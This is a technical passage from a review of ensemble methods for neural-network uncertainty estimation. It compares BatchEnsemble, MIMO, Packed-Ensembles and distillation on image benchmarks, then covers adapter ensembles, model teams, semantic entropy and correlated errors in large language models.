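| Accuracy, shifted images | 55.8% | 57.8% | 54.7% | 57.5% |
| Calibration error, shifted images | 32.3% | 25.1% | 30.8% | 20.6% |
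| Disagreement score, shifted images | – | 0.088 | 0.008 | 0.176 |
| AUROC, unfamiliar images | 89.3% | 88.4% | 88.8% | 92.4% |
| Disagreement score, unfamiliar images | – | 0.122 | 0.010 | 0.277 |

BatchEnsemble performed much like a single network throughout. Its members disagreed roughly 1/18 as much as the deep ensemble's on familiar images and roughly 1/28 as much on unfamiliar ones. In a second experiment, which used a small fully connected network on handwritten digits, BatchEnsemble's members almost never chose different classes, even for corrupted digits or pictures of clothing, and their weights pointed in almost the same direction (cosine similarity near 1).

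BatchEnsemble normally rescales whole channels in a convolutional layer. Zamyatin and colleagues also tried applying the rank-one factors inside each convolution kernel, which adds many more parameters. The disagreement score on CIFAR-10 rose from 0.002 to 0.010 and the AUROC for unfamiliar images rose to 91.1%, but accuracy fell to 93.1%.

Zamyatin and colleagues attribute the conflict with the original results largely to Wen and colleagues' larger networks and longer training. They suspect that much of the original gain came from the extra capacity. But Wen and colleagues compared their BatchEnsemble with a single network of the same width and depth, so size alone cannot explain the gap between the two, though longer training might.

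Other results partly support the explanation based on scale. *Packed-Ensembles for Efficient Uncertainty Estimation* (Laurent, Lafage and colleagues, 2022) found that on CIFAR-100, BatchEnsemble was less accurate than a single network when both used a ResNet-18 (71.2% against 75.1%) but more accurate when both used a WideResNet (82.3% against 80.3%).

The starting values of r and s may matter too. The original paper describes random signs, whereas Zamyatin and colleagues drew the values from a normal distribution with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.5. The weights of two members start with a cosine similarity of about 0.64 under the normal distribution, compared with about 0 under random signs.

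The strongest result in BatchEnsemble's favour comes from a very small network, so scale does not explain it. *Fast and reliable uncertainty quantification with neural network ensembles* used a classifier with about 81,000 parameters to recognise five industrial parts in synthetic images. Eight BatchEnsemble members reached 98.7% accuracy, compared with 98.5% for eight separate networks and 97.7% for a single network.

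The rejection test mixed 1,500 images of these parts with 3,000 images of ten unknown parts, on which every answer is wrong. Each method accepted predictions with a predictive entropy below a threshold. At strict thresholds, about 45% of the single network's accepted answers were correct, compared with about 65% of the deep ensemble's. BatchEnsemble did better than the deep ensemble at every threshold. However, a method with higher entropy overall rejects more inputs at the same threshold, so it can look better without ranking inputs better. In Hofman and colleagues' benchmark, which compared rankings over all coverages on ImageNet, BatchEnsemble had a worse AURC than a single network.

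### MIMO: several inputs at once

MIMO (multi-input multi-output) trains separate subnetworks inside one network without assigning weights to any of them. Havasi and colleagues change only the first and last layers, so that the network takes M images at once and returns M predictions. During training, the images are drawn independently at random, and each output has to classify its own image. With M = 3, the images might show a lorry, a frog and a ship. The frog and the ship don't help classify the lorry, so the first output learns to ignore them. At prediction time, the network receives three copies of the same image, and the average of its three outputs is the ensemble's prediction.

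Fitting several subnetworks into one network requires spare capacity. Havasi and colleagues cite research in which pruning removed 70% to 80% of a network's connections without reducing its accuracy. This suggests there is room for three or four subnetworks. To check that the subnetworks were separate, they varied one input at a time and measured the response of the 8,190 internal units of a WideResNet. Almost every unit responded to only one of the inputs. The subnetworks' predictions also differed from one another about as much as those of separately trained networks.

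The table shows their results on CIFAR-100 with a WideResNet.

| | Accuracy | Calibration error | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 79.8% | 8.6% | 0.63 ms |
| Three heads on a shared body | 79.5% | 4.8% | 0.64 ms |
| TreeNet, three branches | 80.8% | 4.7% | 0.96 ms |
| BatchEnsemble of four | 81.5% | 5.6% | 2.55 ms |
| MIMO, three subnetworks | 82.0% | 2.2% | 0.64 ms |
| Four networks of half the width | 81.5% | 1.7% | 0.82 ms |
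| Deep ensemble of four | 82.7% | 2.1% | 2.54 ms |

MIMO achieved about three quarters of the deep ensemble's gain in accuracy with almost no extra delay, but it does not save much training. Each image appeared four times per batch for 250 epochs, or 1,000 passes through the data, compared with 800 for four separate networks trained for 200 epochs each.

Adding subnetworks eventually hurts performance because each one gets a smaller share of the network's capacity. Performance on the CIFAR datasets peaked at two to four subnetworks. On ImageNet, a ResNet-50 lacked the capacity for even two independent subnetworks, so Havasi and colleagues let them share features. During training, both inputs received the same image with probability ρ. The subnetworks are independent at ρ = 0 and become highly correlated near ρ = 1, like heads on a shared trunk. At ρ = 0.6, MIMO reached 77.5% accuracy, the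 same as a deep ensemble of four and above the single network's 76.1%. A TreeNet with two branches did better than MIMO and the deep ensemble, at 78.1%, although TreeNet and MIMO trained for 150 epochs and the deep ensemble's members for 90.

MIMO also did poorly on the industrial parts. Its accuracy on known parts was 96.6%, lower than a single network's, but it rejected unknown parts about as well as the deep ensemble. Most of its extra entropy on unknown parts came from uncertainty within each subnetwork, and disagreement between the subnetworks increased only slightly.

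### Packed-Ensembles

The four half-width networks in the table above are a simple alternative to sharing weights. Halving the width of every layer cuts the number of weights to about a quarter, so four of these networks are about as large as one ordinary network. They matched BatchEnsemble's accuracy and ran three times as fast. But the way the members are shrunk matters. When Wen and colleagues kept the width and more than halved the depth, four networks reached only 79.1% accuracy on CIFAR-100, compared with 80.3% for BatchEnsemble.

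Packed-Ensembles run such narrow networks together. Laurent and colleagues use grouped layers, which divide the channels into groups and connect each output channel only to the inputs in its own group. If the groups stay separate throughout, one pass through the network runs M independent members that share no weights.

Each member has α/M times the width of the original network, where α is a setting. A further setting, γ, divides each member into subgroups and removes the connections between them. A layer with $C_{\text{in}}$ inputs and $C_{\text{out}}$ outputs then has

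$$M\cdot\frac{\alpha C_{\text{in}}}{M}\cdot\frac{\alpha C_{\text{out}}}{M}\cdot\frac{1}{\gamma} = \frac{\alpha^2}{M\gamma}\,C_{\text{in}}C_{\text{out}}$$

weights. For the 1,000 by 1,000 layer with four members and γ = 1, this is 250,000 weights at α = 1. At α = 2 it is 1,000,000, the same as one ordinary layer, and at α = 4 it is 4,000,000, a full deep ensemble. Setting γ to 2 halves each figure.

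Laurent and colleagues compared four-member ensembles based on ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100, using α = 2 and γ = 2. The AUROC measures how well averaged confidence separates CIFAR-100 images from SVHN house numbers.

| | Accuracy | AUROC, unfamiliar images | Parameters | Operations per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 78.3% | 77.9% | 23.7 million | 1.30 billion |
| BatchEnsemble | 66.6% | 74.6% | 23.8 million | 5.19 billion |
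| MIMO | 79.0% | 76.9% | 24.3 million | 1.30 billion |
| Packed-Ensemble | 81.2% | 81.7% | 15.6 million | 1.00 billion |
| Deep ensemble | 80.9% | 80.8% | 94.8 million | 5.19 billion |

The Packed-Ensemble matched the deep ensemble with 16% of its parameters. With the smaller ResNet-18, it reached 76.4%, compared with 78.2% for the deep ensemble and 75.1% for one network. Laurent and colleagues think a ResNet-18 has too little capacity to divide for this task.

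Packed-Ensembles worked less well on ImageNet. With a ResNet-50 and α = 3, the Packed-Ensemble had more than twice the parameters of a single network but almost the same accuracy (77.9% against 77.8%), while the deep ensemble reached 79.2%. With a ResNet-50 four times as wide and α = 2, the Packed-Ensemble reached 81.3%, about halfway between the single network (80.2%) and the deep ensemble (82.1%).

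These tests measured how well the method detects unfamiliar images, and the results depended on the score. For a Packed-Ensemble of four on CIFAR-100 with γ = 1, AUROC was 85.6% with the largest logit, 83.6% with predictive entropy, 80.6% with averaged confidence, 77.1% with the disagreement score and 73.1% with the share of dissenting votes. With 16 members of the same width, the disagreement score performed nearly as well as entropy. None of these figures measures how well the method ranks its errors on familiar images.

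Laurent and colleagues also tested which kind of randomness the members need. When the members had the same starting weights and batches and trained with exactly repeatable arithmetic, they stayed identical, and accuracy was 77.6%. Graphics processors can add numbers in a varying order, which changes the rounding. Allowing only this variation raised the disagreement score from 0 to 0.15 and accuracy to 80.9%, about as much as different starting weights did. Tiny differences can therefore grow into useful ones during training, as long as the members have separate weights.

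Packed-Ensembles run more slowly than their operation counts suggest, because current software handles grouped layers inefficiently. With 16-bit numbers, a Packed-Ensemble processed about 3,400 images per second, compared with 5,700 for one network and 1,600 for a deep ensemble. With 32-bit numbers, it trained more slowly than the deep ensemble, taking about 175 seconds per epoch compared with 145.

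### Distilling an ensemble into one network

Distillation trains a full ensemble first and then a single network, the student, to imitate it. Wen and colleagues trace the idea to Bucila and colleagues, who compressed large ensembles into smaller, faster models in 2006, and to Hinton and colleagues, who distilled an ensemble into one neural network in 2015. If q is the student's prediction, training usually minimises the cross-entropy between the ensemble's averaged probabilities and q:

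$$-\sum_k \bar p_k \ln q_k$$

The minimum is at $q = \bar p$, so a perfect student returns the ensemble's average at the cost of one network. Training the student on each member's prediction in turn would not teach it about their disagreement, because the average of these losses is exactly the same expression. In terms of Kullback-Leibler divergence (KL),

$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_m \mathrm{KL}(p_m\,\|\,q) = \mathrm{KL}(\bar p\,\|\,q) + \text{disagreement score}$$

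The student can reduce only the first term. It would return 0.60 for input A, where all three members gave 0.60, and also for input B, where they gave 0.95, 0.80 and 0.05. Training could not remove the 0.374 nats of disagreement on B from the loss.

This loss need not matter much for rejecting errors on familiar data. Averaged confidence and predictive entropy depend only on the ensemble's average prediction, so a student that matched the average perfectly would reject inputs in the same order as the ensemble. But it could not provide the disagreement score, the votes that Black and colleagues count in their test, or the range of probabilities that the credal wrapper uses to detect unfamiliar images.

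In practice, a student network copies an ensemble imperfectly, partly because of the inputs it learns from. The ensemble's members have usually fitted their training images, so their average prediction on those images is often close to the original label, and the student learns little from it about how they behave on other images. Extra unlabelled images can help, especially ones on which the members are uncertain. Galil and colleagues found that distillation raised error-detection AUROC even when the imitated network ranked its own errors poorly, so imitation can also improve a network's ranking for reasons other than the quality of the ranking it imitates.

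Malinin and colleagues (2020) proposed a way to keep some of the disagreement in *Ensemble Distribution Distillation*. Their student predicts a Dirichlet distribution, which is a distribution over sets of class probabilities. It has one positive parameter $\alpha_k$ per class (unrelated to the α of Packed-Ensembles), and training maximises the likelihood of the members' predictions:

$$\text{loss} = -\frac{1}{M}\sum_m \ln \mathrm{Dir}(p_m \mid \alpha_1,\dots,\alpha_K)$$

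With $\alpha_0$ for the sum of the parameters, the average probability of class k is $\alpha_k/\alpha_0$ and its variance is

$$\frac{\bar p_k(1-\bar p_k)}{\alpha_0+1}$$

A large sum of the Dirichlet parameters means that the members agree. On input A, the best-fitting sum grows without limit. On input B, a Dirichlet distribution with the same mean and variance as the members has parameters of about 0.33 and 0.22 and a disagreement score of about 0.40 nats, close to the members' 0.374. Malinin and colleagues found that a student that predicts a Dirichlet distribution detected both errors and unfamiliar inputs better than a student that had learned only the members' average.

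A Dirichlet distribution has only one number, $\alpha_0$, to describe the spread across all classes. Suppose one member predicts (0.5, 0.5, 0) and another predicts (0.5, 0, 0.5). They agree about the first class and disagree about the other two, but any Dirichlet distribution that lets the second and third probabilities vary must let the first vary too. *Hydra* (Tran and colleagues, 2020) avoids this limit with a shared trunk and one head per member. Each head learns to imitate a different member, so the heads have different training targets, unlike those of an ordinary multi-head network.

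The table compares the resources needed for four members, relative to one ordinary network. The figures for BatchEnsemble, MIMO, Packed-Ensembles and the deep ensemble come from Laurent and colleagues' ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100 with 16-bit numbers, where training is measured in time per epoch. Havasi and colleagues' recipe for MIMO needs far more training than the table shows. The prediction figures in the first two rows come from their measurements of three heads and three branches. The diversity results come from different networks and datasets, so only the two CIFAR-10 scores are directly comparable.

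| | Training cost | Parameters | Prediction time | Measured diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads on a shared trunk | Little over 1 | Little over 1 | 1.0 | Predictions nearly identical |
| TreeNet | Depends on branching point | Depends on branching point | 1.5 | More than heads, less than separate networks |
| BatchEnsemble | 2.4 | 1.0 | 3.0 | Disagreement score 0.002 on CIFAR-10 |
| MIMO | 1.1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | About the same as separate networks |
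| Packed-Ensemble | 2.3 | 0.7 | 1.7 | Disagreement score 0.15 on CIFAR-100 |
| Distilled average | About 5, including the ensemble | 1 | 1 | None |
| Distilled Dirichlet | About 5, including the ensemble | 1 | 1 | One value for the overall spread |
| Deep ensemble | 3.8 | 4.0 | 3.6 | Disagreement score 0.037 on CIFAR-10 |

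## Ensembles of language models

Deep ensembles require training every member from scratch, which is rarely affordable for large language models. Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026) note in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* that training even one additional model adds a significant cost. Storage is also a problem, since a model with 8 billion parameters takes up 16 GB at two bytes per parameter, and five separate copies would take up 80 GB. Researchers therefore either train several small add-ons for one existing model or put the same question to several existing models.

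### Adapters, other models and repeated samples

The usual add-on is a low-rank adapter, or LoRA. It leaves the pretrained weights of a layer, W₀, unchanged and adds the product of two thin matrices, the only parts that training changes:

$$W = W_0 + BA$$

If the layer has 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, W₀ has a million weights. A rank-8 adapter has only 16,000, because B is 1,000 by 8 and A is 8 by 1,000. *Bayesian Sparse Low-Rank Adaptation for Large Language Model Uncertainty Estimation* (Zhang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) used adapters with about 4.5 million parameters for a Llama model with 8 billion. Five of these would add less than 0.3% to the model's size. Prediction would still take about five times the computation of a single model, because each adapter needs its own run through the whole model.

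Combining existing models, such as a Llama, a Qwen and a Gemma, requires no training. These models have different developers and training data, so they can differ more than adapters on one base model. Neither approach gives a deep ensemble in the strict sense, because models adapted from one base share most of their weights and existing models usually differ in architecture.

A third option, which takes less compute, is to sample one model repeatedly. A language model picks each token at random from its predicted probabilities, so it can answer the same question in different ways. Self-consistency takes a majority vote over these answers. The weights stay the same, so sampling measures only the uncertainty within one ensemble member. In *The Anatomy of Uncertainty in LLMs*, Taparia, Senanayake and colleagues (2026) asked a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model for Walter Matthau's first film.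 It consistently answered *The Gangster* instead of the correct *The Kentuckian*, so more samples would only have made the wrong answer look more certain.

### From class probabilities to written answers

On a multiple-choice question, a language model works as an ordinary classifier. Its probabilities for the next token include one for each option letter, and an ensemble can average these over its members. Averaged confidence, predictive entropy and the disagreement score then work as they do for images.

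Free text has no fixed list of classes, as Kang, Bakman and colleagues (2025) explain in *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, and the model produces a new set of probabilities at every token. The probability of a whole answer y is the product

$$p(y\mid x) = \prod_t p(y_t \mid x, y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})$$

An ensemble can average its members' probabilities for each token or for whole answers. Either way, the probability of an answer is split among its different wordings. Manchingal, Nikolenko and Cuzzolin (2026), in *Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty*, give an example in which five adapters were given a passage about Diwali and asked what families make for the event. The adapters' probabilities for the first token "special" ranged from 0.03 to 0.94, mainly because some adapters gave more probability to a capital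 S. But for every adapter, the probabilities of complete answers with the same meaning added up to between 0.78 and 0.87.

Semantic entropy avoids counting paraphrases as different answers. It is computed by sampling several answers, grouping those that mean the same thing and taking the entropy of the groups' shares. Another language model can judge whether two answers are equivalent. The same calculation works for an ensemble when the models' answers are pooled. For example, if four models each answer a question ten times, three might always answer 1913 and the fourth always 1912. Each model then has a semantic entropy of zero, but the shares over all 40 answers are 0.75 and 0.25, which gives an entropy of 0.56 nats, all of it due to disagreement between the models.

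Entropy across samples is the same whichever answer the system returns, so it measures uncertainty about the question as a whole. Confidence in the returned answer can be measured by the share of samples that agree with it, which is the counterpart of averaged confidence.

### Entropy and disagreement in adapter ensembles

Manchingal and colleagues compared how well predictive entropy and disagreement detect the model's own wrong answers, which they call hallucination detection, and corrupted inputs. If a question came with a passage or supporting fact, they corrupted that and left the question intact. Otherwise, they replaced the question and kept the answer side.

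They trained five adapters for each of three base models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The adapters differed in random seed, rank, learning rate, modified layers and training data resample. CoQA and TriviaQA require short written answers, while OpenBookQA and ARC-Challenge are multiple-choice science tests. The table gives the AUROC for Gemma-2-9B.

| | Own errors: entropy | Own errors: disagreement | Own errors: credal score | Corrupted input: entropy | Corrupted input: disagreement | Corrupted input: credal score |
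|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoQA | 80.6% | 72.3% | 84.4% | 83.0% | 85.4% | 87.3% |
| TriviaQA, with passage | 84.7% | 78.7% | 85.0% | 68.3% | 72.3% | 88.2% |
| TriviaQA, no passage | 77.7% | 70.6% | 83.3% | 69.3% | 69.9% | 70.1% |
| OpenBookQA | 94.4% | 94.1% | 94.2% | 76.6% | 76.7% | 78.1% |
| ARC-Challenge | 83.4% | 81.5% | 83.0% | 74.2% | 70.2% | 78.3% |

Entropy was better than disagreement at finding the model's own errors on all five datasets, by 6 to 8 points where the answers were free text. Disagreement was better at finding corrupted inputs on four of the five, but by 4 points at most, and entropy was better by 4 points on ARC-Challenge. On two of those four, disagreement led by less than a point, which is too small to mean much with 500 to 1,000 inputs. The other two base models showed the same pattern. Disagreement was better at detecting corrupted passages in three of four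 comparisons, with its largest lead on TriviaQA with Qwen (83.6% against 74.9%).

In the earlier image results, entropy was similarly better for ranking errors on familiar data, while disagreement was sometimes better for unusual inputs. At 80% coverage, entropy also gave higher accuracy than disagreement in ten of the 15 combinations of three base models and five datasets. Disagreement gave higher accuracy in three, and two were ties.

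The credal score is 1 minus the lowest probability that any adapter gives to the chosen answer. It was the best of the three scores on all the corrupted inputs and on the model's own errors for the free-text datasets. However, the free-text comparison is uneven because the credal score uses complete answers grouped by meaning, while the ensemble's entropy and disagreement use only the first token. When the credal score also used only the first token, its AUROC for the model's own errors on TriviaQA fell to 74.4% with the passage and 70.6% without, below entropy in both cases. Most of its advantage on TriviaQA therefore seems to come from comparing meanings. On the multiple-choice tests, where all three scores use the first token, entropy was slightly better at finding errors.

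Manchingal and colleagues also use the adapters' probabilities to decide when to answer. The system gives a single answer only if the lowest probability any adapter gives it is higher than the highest probability any adapter gives to each alternative. Otherwise it returns all the answers that remain possible. This rule needs no threshold, but it responds more to disagreement between adapters than to uncertainty they share. On input A from the earlier example, where all three members gave class 1 a probability of 0.60, the system would answer despite an estimated 40% chance of error. On input B, where the members gave 0.95, 0.80 and 0.05, it would return both classes.

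On CoQA, the three adapter ensembles answered 31% to 48% of the questions, and 91% to 96% of those answers were correct. Selecting the same share of questions by each ensemble's lowest entropy gave about the same accuracy. When the passages were corrupted, the ensembles answered only 4% to 8% of the questions.

Training took about one GPU-hour per adapter. Generating the candidate answers for a CoQA question took 7 to 12 seconds, and comparing their meanings took another 5 to 12. Semantic entropy from 16 samples of a single model took 2 to 3 seconds.

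### When adapters barely differ

Taparia and colleagues found no useful signal from adapter disagreement on factual questions. They separated three sources of uncertainty by changing one part of the process at a time:

1. For the input, they asked the same question in five paraphrases.
2. For the model's knowledge, they put the question to five adapters trained with different random seeds.
3. For decoding, they sampled five answers from one model.

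Each time, they grouped the answers by meaning and used semantic entropy to predict whether the model's answer was wrong. GSM8K is a set of school mathematics problems.

| AUROC for wrong answers | Paraphrases | Adapters | Repeated samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, Llama 3 8B | 70.5% | 49.9% | 73.1% |
| TriviaQA, Gemma 3 27B | 76.1% | 49.8% | 63.6% |
| GSM8K, Llama 3 8B | 51.8% | 59.8% | 53.3% |
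| GSM8K, Gemma 3 27B | 33.4% | 50.0% | 38.3% |

On TriviaQA, the adapters did no better than chance, while rewording the question or sampling again did much better. On GSM8K, no method worked well. Two of the Gemma scores were far below 50%, which means answers with more variation were more often right.

The contrast with Manchingal and colleagues' results may come from how the adapters were trained and how their outputs were used. Taparia and colleagues changed only the seed and used only each adapter's most likely answer. If all five adapters wrote the same answer, the score was zero even if each gave it a low probability. We would expect an AUROC so close to 50% if this happened on nearly every question. Manchingal and colleagues kept the probabilities and deliberately varied the training. They did not train a seed-only ensemble for comparison, so it is unclear which difference matters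 more.

Taparia and colleagues suggest a different response to each of the three sources of uncertainty: asking the user to clarify an ambiguous question, looking up missing facts, or changing the sampling method. The scores for the three sources cannot simply be added, because the sources overlap. For example, an ambiguous question also makes repeated samples vary more.

### Adapter ensembles and Bayesian adapters

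A Bayesian adapter replaces several trained adapters with a probability distribution over the weights of one, and averages predictions over random draws from that distribution. Laplace-LoRA trains an ordinary adapter and then estimates how far its weights could move without fitting the data much worse. BLoB learns the spread of the weights during training. DALorRA, from Zhang and colleagues, learns how often to switch off each of the adapter's rank components.

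They compared these methods with an ensemble of ordinary adapters on Llama-3.1-8B. The table averages their results over six reasoning datasets.

| | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| One ordinary adapter | 85.1% | 12.1% |
| Ensemble of adapters | 85.8% | 10.2% |
| Laplace-LoRA | 84.5% | 5.5% |
| BLoB | 84.5% | 4.7% |
| DALorRA | 85.1% | 4.1% |

The ensemble was the most accurate method on four of the six datasets, but its probabilities were much too confident. Zhang and colleagues also measured AUROC on TriviaQA to test how well the methods ranked errors, but they left out the ensemble. DALorRA reached 82.1%, and three other Bayesian methods reached 78.4% to 81.9%.

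Manchingal and colleagues' experiments fill part of this gap. On the three free-text datasets, Gemma with Laplace-LoRA had a slightly higher AUROC for detecting its own errors than the ensemble did using entropy. But the two systems gave different answers, and the ensemble's were more often right. On TriviaQA without a passage, accuracy at 80% coverage was 83.5% for the ensemble and 75.0% for Laplace-LoRA. The ensemble was also better at detecting corrupted ARC-Challenge questions, with an AUROC of 74.2%, compared with 52.8% for Laplace-LoRA. Random draws around one trained adapter apparently vary less on such questions than separately trained adapters.

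Bayesian adapters mainly save training time and storage. *Bayesian-LoRA* (2026) reports about 1.2 times the training time of one ordinary adapter and almost the same memory use. DALorRA trained faster than an ordinary adapter, but with ten draws per prediction it took six to eight times as long to answer.

### Teams of different models

Till, Smeaton and colleagues (2025), in *Teaming LLMs to Detect and Mitigate Hallucinations*, combine different models in four steps:

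1. Divide a budget of 40 answers equally among the models.
2. Group the answers that are equivalent.
3. Return the answer with the most votes.
4. Use the entropy of the groups' shares as the rejection score.

They compared this with drawing all 40 answers from one model. Their pool had 15 models of 6 to 141 billion parameters, and they averaged results over 11 tasks in reasoning, general knowledge and specialist subjects. The answers were option letters or mathematical results, so a program could compare them without judging meaning.

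The table covers 586 teams of strong, evenly matched models. Gains are relative, so a 1.3% gain raises 80% accuracy to about 81%. The last column is the area under the curve that plots accuracy against the share of rejected questions.

| Team compared with | Accuracy | Error-detection AUROC | Accuracy with rejection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best single member | +1.3% | +1.8% | +2.8% |
| Median member | +3.7% | +5.6% | +5.4% |
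| Worst member | +9.7% | +18.8% | +16.2% |

About 92% of the 586 teams beat their best member on both accuracy and AUROC, and all of them beat it on accuracy with rejection. Comparing a team with its median member may be more realistic, because users often don't know in advance which model will do best on their questions. But the teams reuse the same 15 models and 11 tasks, so their results are far from independent.

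Sampling answers from an ensemble of models can cost less than sampling the same number from its best member. Suppose the strongest model costs 1 cent per answer and three others cost 0.2 cents each. Forty answers from the strongest model cost 40 cents, while ten from each of the four cost 16 cents. Till and colleagues show an example of an ensemble that was both cheaper and better than any of its members. But both methods cost far more than asking one model once.

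Weak members can make the rejection score less reliable because their wrong answers raise the entropy on questions that the strong members got right. Among ensembles chosen only for having evenly matched members, 68% beat their best member on AUROC, compared with 92% when the members also had to be strong. A majority can also outvote the only model that answers an obscure question correctly.

In Hamidieh and colleagues' method, one model supplies the answer and the others only check it. They measure similarity in meaning between two of the model's own answers, and between its answers and those of the other models:

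$$\underbrace{1-\text{cross-similarity}}_{\text{total uncertainty}} = \underbrace{1-\text{self-similarity}}_{\text{doubt within the model}} + \underbrace{\text{self-similarity}-\text{cross-similarity}}_{\text{disagreement}}$$

If a model's answers have an average similarity of 0.95 to each other but only 0.40 to other models' answers, its total uncertainty is 0.60, of which 0.05 comes from differences among its own answers and 0.55 from disagreement with the other models.

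One study tested five models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on ten tasks, using two answers from each of the five models or ten from one. Total uncertainty had the lowest AURC on every task, averaging 0.268, compared with 0.315 for self-consistency and 0.364 for disagreement alone. Disagreement was most useful where self-consistency failed. Among the 5% of answers on which a model was most consistent, wrong answers had clearly higher disagreement than right ones. A cascade that consults other models only when the first is unsure would miss these errors.

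The method works best when a question has one correct answer. Two good summaries of an article can differ widely, so disagreement between them is a poor sign of error. The benefit is also smaller at high coverage. On TriviaQA, accuracy at 90% coverage was 64.0% with either self-consistency or total uncertainty, while at 80% coverage it was 69.0% with self-consistency and 70.2% with total uncertainty.

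### Do different models make the same mistakes?

All these methods depend on members making different errors. Adapters are most at risk of sharing errors, because they all inherit everything the base model has learned. When Manchingal and colleagues corrupted the CoQA passages, their three ensembles still gave 37 answers, of which only about 11 were right.

Models from different developers share mistakes too. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong option when both are wrong. The rate was 60% among 71 models on the HELM leaderboard, compared with 33% if they had chosen wrong options at random. It was 42% among 349 models on a Hugging Face leaderboard, where most questions have ten options, compared with 13% by chance. Agreement was higher for models from the same company or with the same architecture.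 It was also higher for more accurate models, even after accounting for shared company and architecture.

Random choice is a weak baseline because people and models both choose some wrong options more often than others. But these options harm an ensemble in the same way that shared training data does, by making its members more likely to agree on a wrong answer.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found even stronger links in forecasting. On 568 questions, the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77, against 0.1 to 0.3 reported for human forecasters. If M forecasts are unbiased, with equal error variance σ² and correlation ρ, the error variance of their average is

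$$\sigma^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{M}\right)$$

With ρ = 0.77, averaging three models removes only 15% of the variance, and averaging any number can remove at most 23%. With ρ = 0.2, averaging three forecasts would remove 53%. The comparison with people is rough, because the human figures come from other studies and a surprising event makes every forecaster wrong in the same direction.

Correlations vary with the task and the models. On everyday calculations, *The ORCA Benchmark* (2025) compared which tasks each model got right. The highest correlation was 0.65, between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.2, while Gemini 2.5 Flash had correlations of about 0.38 to 0.54 with most of the others.

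Till and colleagues found that teams of stronger models beat their best member more reliably, which is unexpected if accurate models share more errors. They suggest that a stronger model also repeats its own mistakes more consistently, which makes self-consistency worse at detecting them. Other models could then help more, even if their errors are more alike. The largest model they tested had 141 billion parameters, and the balance between these two effects could change for more capable models.

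Choosing ensemble members for diversity can reduce the overlap in their errors. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) estimated how differently 38 models write by compressing their answers to open-ended prompts. Two answers share a lot of structure if they compress much better together than apart. The researchers corrected for answer length and character frequency, then tested whether the measure predicted shared wrong answers on ten unrelated benchmarks.

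Pairs of models that wrote more differently shared fewer wrong answers on all ten, after adjustment for accuracy and similarity of meaning. The correlation was modest, averaging −0.22. Differences in meaning did not predict fewer shared errors once the compression measure was held fixed. Tieman and Markou then formed teams of five that answered only when at least three members agreed. Teams chosen for diversity gave about a tenth fewer wrong answers than equally capable random teams, and slightly more correct ones. The selection uses only the models' answers to ordinary prompts and needs no labelled data.
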